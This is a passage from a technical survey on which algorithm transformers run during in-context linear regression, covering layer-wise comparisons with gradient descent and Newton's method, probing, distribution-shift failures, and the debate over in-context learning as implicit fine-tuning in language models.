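- They changed the range of the inputs and the size of β. The layer and the gradient step got worse together, by the same amount.
- They applied the trained layer repeatedly, with a damping factor of 0.75, and its loss fell exactly as it does for repeated gradient steps.

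The second check is the most informative about behaviour. The trained layer and the proposed algorithm both get worse when the inputs grow, whereas least squares would not, so this shared failure is stronger evidence than a shared success would be. Together with the agreement in the weights, it settles which algorithm this layer runs.

The evidence is weaker for deeper linear models. A model with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and matched the curvature-corrected version. For a two-layer model that reuses its weights, the corrected version has only one step size and one correction strength to fit, and averaging the weights still worked. For five layers with separate weights, the corrected version has ten fitted parameters. Its predictions matched the model's almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss. The alignment was worse still with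 softmax attention and layer normalisation, which rescales each token to a standard size.

### Progress from layer to layer

If a deep transformer runs an iterative algorithm, its intermediate layers should hold intermediate answers. Fu and colleagues tested this on a 12-layer GPT-2 model with d = 20, up to 40 examples and mostly noiseless labels. They froze the network, trained a new linear readout for each layer, and looked for the number of iterations at which a known algorithm's errors best matched that layer's errors.

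From about the third layer to the ninth, each layer corresponded to roughly three more iterations of Newton's method. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match a layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers gave predictions close to those of least squares.

They repeated the test with half of the input variances at 100 and half at 1, in new random directions for every prompt, so a fixed preconditioner could not correct for them. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps on these prompts, while the transformer matched Newton's method after 21 iterations, as it had with equal variances.

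This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but weaker evidence for Newton's method. Fu and colleagues claim only that the model approximates some second-order method, meaning one that uses the curvature of the loss. BFGS, which estimates the curvature iteratively, matched the layers in the same linear way. Fu and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can reach the same speed by approximating the inverse implicitly, so the dispute between "gradient descent" and "Newton" is partly about terminology.

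The trained network also differs from the one that Fu and colleagues construct. Their proof uses one layer per Newton iteration and eight more to set up and read out the answer, so 12 layers would allow four iterations, not 21. Linear attention alone also cannot explain the speed. One linear attention layer at most triples the degree of the polynomial it receives, but three Newton iterations raise the highest power of XᵀX about eightfold. The softmax or the feed-forward networks must contribute, or the match must be approximate. The figure of three iterations per layer also depends on where Newton's method starts. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of XᵀX, which takes about nine iterations to reach the weakest direction of a typical 40-example context, compared with about five when starting from a multiple of the identity.

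One-head models could imitate least squares with a hidden size of 32 or 64, but not with a smaller one. The trained models therefore cannot be using the published form of the Sherman–Morrison construction, which would need 400 numbers per token for d = 20.

For ridge regression, the layer test works best on short contexts, where gradient descent needs many more steps than Newton's method. In the running example, with 200 context examples, the step counts are too close to tell which algorithm the transformer runs by comparing layers.

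### Reading the internal state

Probes test whether a transformer's hidden states encode the intermediate quantities that an algorithm would have to compute. Akyürek and colleagues froze a transformer trained on tasks with d = 4 and trained small networks as probes to recover two vectors from its hidden states, Xᵀy and the least squares estimate of β. The probes recovered both accurately from the later layers but not from the input layer. Xᵀy was recoverable from about layer 7 and the estimate of β from about layer 12, which is the order in which an algorithm would need them.

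A probe with enough capacity might itself compute Xᵀy from a stored copy of the examples. To check for this, Akyürek and colleagues trained a second transformer on tasks that all had the same β, which can be solved without learning from the context. Probes did significantly worse on that model. The probes also had to be nonlinear, whereas the constructions store these quantities as plain entries of a token.

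Finding Xᵀy and an estimate of β with a probe doesn't identify the algorithm, because gradient descent, Newton's method and direct inversion all use Xᵀy and end with an estimate of β. It also doesn't show that later layers use what the probe finds, but an intervention can test that. If a layer stores the ridge estimate (0.91, 1) for the worked prompt, and we overwrite it with (0, 1), the prediction for (1, −1) should move from −0.09 to −1. If the prediction stays the same, later layers don't use the stored vector to make it. To tell the algorithms apart, one would have to overwrite something only one of them uses, such as an approximate inverse of XᵀX + λI.

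In very small models, researchers can read the algorithm from the weights. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026) studies regression on one input with an intercept, where the least squares slope is C/V, the covariance of inputs and labels divided by the variance of the inputs. Linear attention can multiply but not divide, so gradient descent replaces the division with repeated multiplication and addition. Hagiwara's two-layer network instead divides in one step, using layer normalisation. In the second layer, every token holds V, −V and two much smaller entries proportional to ±C. The standard deviation of these four numbers is almost exactly V/√2, so when layer normalisation divides by it, the small entries become multiples of C/V.

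After training with a penalty that favours sparse weights, the network mainly used this closed form. In the follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, Hagiwara (2026) acknowledges that the construction did not fully explain the first trained network. The construction had ignored the query token's effect on the averages, which is only safe in long contexts. After adding a mask that removes the query token from those sums, and allowing for different weights that give the same output, Hagiwara reports that the trained network does use the closed form. Both papers train on the least squares prediction rather than a noisy label, and the sparsity penalty helps produce weights that people can interpret. The result shows that training a model with a single input can produce an algorithm other than gradient descent.

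### Where the match breaks down

The strongest evidence against the claim that transformers learn a general regression algorithm comes from prompts unlike those in pretraining. Garg and colleagues multiplied either the inputs or the coefficients by a constant and measured the error with 40 examples. Least squares has an error of zero in every column:

| Scale factor | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
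| Inputs scaled | 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |
| Coefficients scaled | 0.0012 | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |

When the inputs had very unequal variances, the transformer did about as well as least squares for the first ten examples, but then its error stopped falling.

These failures rule out exact least squares, but the first row does not rule out an iterative solver. A solver with a fixed number of steps and a fixed step size also works only for a range of input scales. It stops before converging if the inputs are too small and diverges if they are too large. When the inputs have unequal variances, it can likewise stop before converging in some directions. The model that Fu and colleagues trained on such inputs handled them well, so the limit seems to come from the pretraining data rather than the architecture.

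The second row is harder to reconcile with any standard solver. Least squares, ridge regression and a fixed number of gradient or Newton steps from zero are all linear in the labels, so tripling β triples every error. The squared error should rise at most ninefold, to 0.0054, but it rose to 0.0278, so the transformer's predictions are not exactly linear in the labels. One can test linearity without a reference algorithm by keeping the inputs fixed, adding two sets of labels together, and checking whether the prediction is the sum of the two separate predictions.

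Garg and colleagues also found that the transformer was robust to queries unlike the context inputs. In one test, the context inputs all lay in one orthant (every coordinate had a fixed sign) and the query usually lay in another. A method that relies on nearby examples would fail badly here, but the transformer's error with 40 examples was 0.004, higher than usual but still small. When the query was orthogonal to all the context inputs, the transformer predicted close to zero, as ridge regression does.

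Adversarial prompts are a more severe test than typical prompts because an attacker searches for the worst case. According to Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Anwar and colleagues (2024) found that such attacks on in-context linear regression transfer poorly between transformers and classical learning algorithms, and between transformers trained from different random seeds. If a transformer and ridge regression performed the same computation, a prompt that misleads one should mislead the other. Poor transfer between seeds suggests that each network adds its own errors to a shared average behaviour.

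For ridge regression, we can calculate how far an attacker could move the prediction by changing a label. Changing label yⱼ by δ changes the prediction by δ·xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹xⱼ. For the query (1, −1) in the worked prompt, the factors multiplying δ for the four labels are −0.07, 0.43, −0.16 and −0.34. If changing one label by 1 moves a model's prediction by much more than 0.43, the model is not running ridge regression on that prompt, however well it does on average. A model can agree well with ridge regression on average and still be attacked successfully. The average agreement supports using the model on prompts like those in pretraining, but the attacks show that the ridge formula gives no guarantee about the model's worst errors.

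A transformer may not learn the algorithm it was trained to imitate. For classification, Zhang and Cao train one softmax attention layer to reproduce a single step of gradient descent, and prove that it converges to normalised gradient descent instead. The architecture causes this change because each example's contribution to the gradient is an exponential, and the softmax divides these exponentials by their sum.

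In the 2024 version of their paper, Lu and colleagues wrote that no clear consensus had emerged on which algorithm full transformers use for linear regression. In both of his 2026 papers, Hagiwara still calls it "unclear" whether training produces the algorithms that others have constructed. This is too pessimistic for a single linear layer, where theorems and direct comparison of weights both show that training finds one preconditioned gradient step. It is a fair description of deep softmax models. Their predictions on typical prompts are close to the Bayes predictor's, and their layers converge faster than plain gradient descent, but neither fact identifies which algorithm they run.

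### Language models

A separate dispute concerns whether models trained on ordinary text perform gradient descent in context. Dai and colleagues (2023) argued that they do, as a kind of implicit fine-tuning. The argument uses the same algebra that shows how one linear attention layer performs a gradient step. Training any linear layer for one step changes its output for a new input q by Σᵢ eᵢ(xᵢᵀq), where the xᵢ are training inputs and the eᵢ are error signals. This sum is linear attention with keys xᵢ and values eᵢ. They also ran experiments on language tasks and concluded that models learning in context behave like models fine-tuned on the same examples.

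The algebra shows that attention can have the form of a gradient step, but experiments have to establish whether the values a language model computes are the error signals of any sensible loss.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that two claims have been confused. The first is that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent on a given task. The second is that the weights produced by training on natural text do so on any well-defined task. The regression experiments support only the first, because the model is trained and tested on the same kind of prompt.

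Shen and colleagues' theoretical objection is that gradient descent on a batch gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, whereas language models are sensitive to order. They presented eight examples from a news classification dataset in ten different orders to LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The output probabilities varied much more across orders than they did after fine-tuning on the same examples, even with optimisers that process examples one at a time. This rules out exact equivalence with gradient descent, and would also rule out exact equivalence with ridge regression. The model could still approximate either algorithm, since a transformer that processes text from left to right will usually be at least slightly sensitive to order.

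They also note that the weight matrices in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros at LLaMA's size, while the real matrices are far less sparse. This argument is weaker, because a change of coordinates inside the network can make a sparse matrix dense without affecting any output. The rank of the matrices would be a better measure. They also found that the language model GPT-J's in-context ability stayed about the same late in training while its weights kept changing, but many different sets of weights can implement the same algorithm.

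Their main experiment compared LLaMA-7B given examples in its prompt with the same model fine-tuned on those examples, using one to eight examples from four classification datasets. Because no one knows which part of the model an implicit gradient step would change, they fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of a single layer. In-context learning was usually more accurate, and it ranked the likely next words differently. The ten most probable words overlapped less between in-context learning and fine-tuning than between two in-context runs that had the same examples in different orders.

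Fine-tuning the whole model also needed far more data:

| Accuracy after fine-tuning | AGNews | CB | SST-2 | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 512 examples | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Shen and colleagues report that fine-tuning on 512 examples gave accuracy comparable to in-context learning with only a few. They suggest that the model identifies the task from the examples and then relies on what it learned in pretraining. That would fit a Bayesian account in which pretraining supplies a strong prior, but the experiment did not test that account.

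The results count against the broad claim, but not against every form of it. The fine-tuning runs lasted 200 epochs, whereas the constructions correspond to one or a few steps per layer. When Shen and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with one another, at different learning rates and stages of training, most pairs also had little overlap. Low overlap with in-context learning is therefore stronger evidence against a match with these particular runs than against a match with gradient descent in general. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every part of the model where an implicit update might occur, and describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

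Later work has brought the small models somewhat closer to language models. In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) applied the alignment measures of von Oswald and colleagues to classification with a cross-entropy loss, the loss used for predicting words. They compared trained one-layer models with formulas derived beforehand. The linear layer matched one ordinary gradient step, while the softmax layer matched a gradient step on nonlinear features of the inputs. The softmax denominator makes this step smaller when many examples lie close to the query.

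This extends the evidence to softmax attention, but the formula for the gradient step is itself a softmax attention layer with simple weights. The result therefore shows that training produces those weights, without showing that the model contains a separate optimiser. The models also had a single layer and were trained directly on the classification task, so Shen and colleagues' objection still applies.

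The most specific test on regression models compares the fitted penalty with σ²/ψ². This test has no counterpart for language models because it requires a known distribution of tasks, and nobody can write one down for natural text. If a language model predicted well on numerical regression prompts, we could still compare its predictions with those of ridge regression at many penalties. But we could not tell from a good fit at one penalty whether that penalty was the right one for the model's prior or just the closest match in a flexible family.
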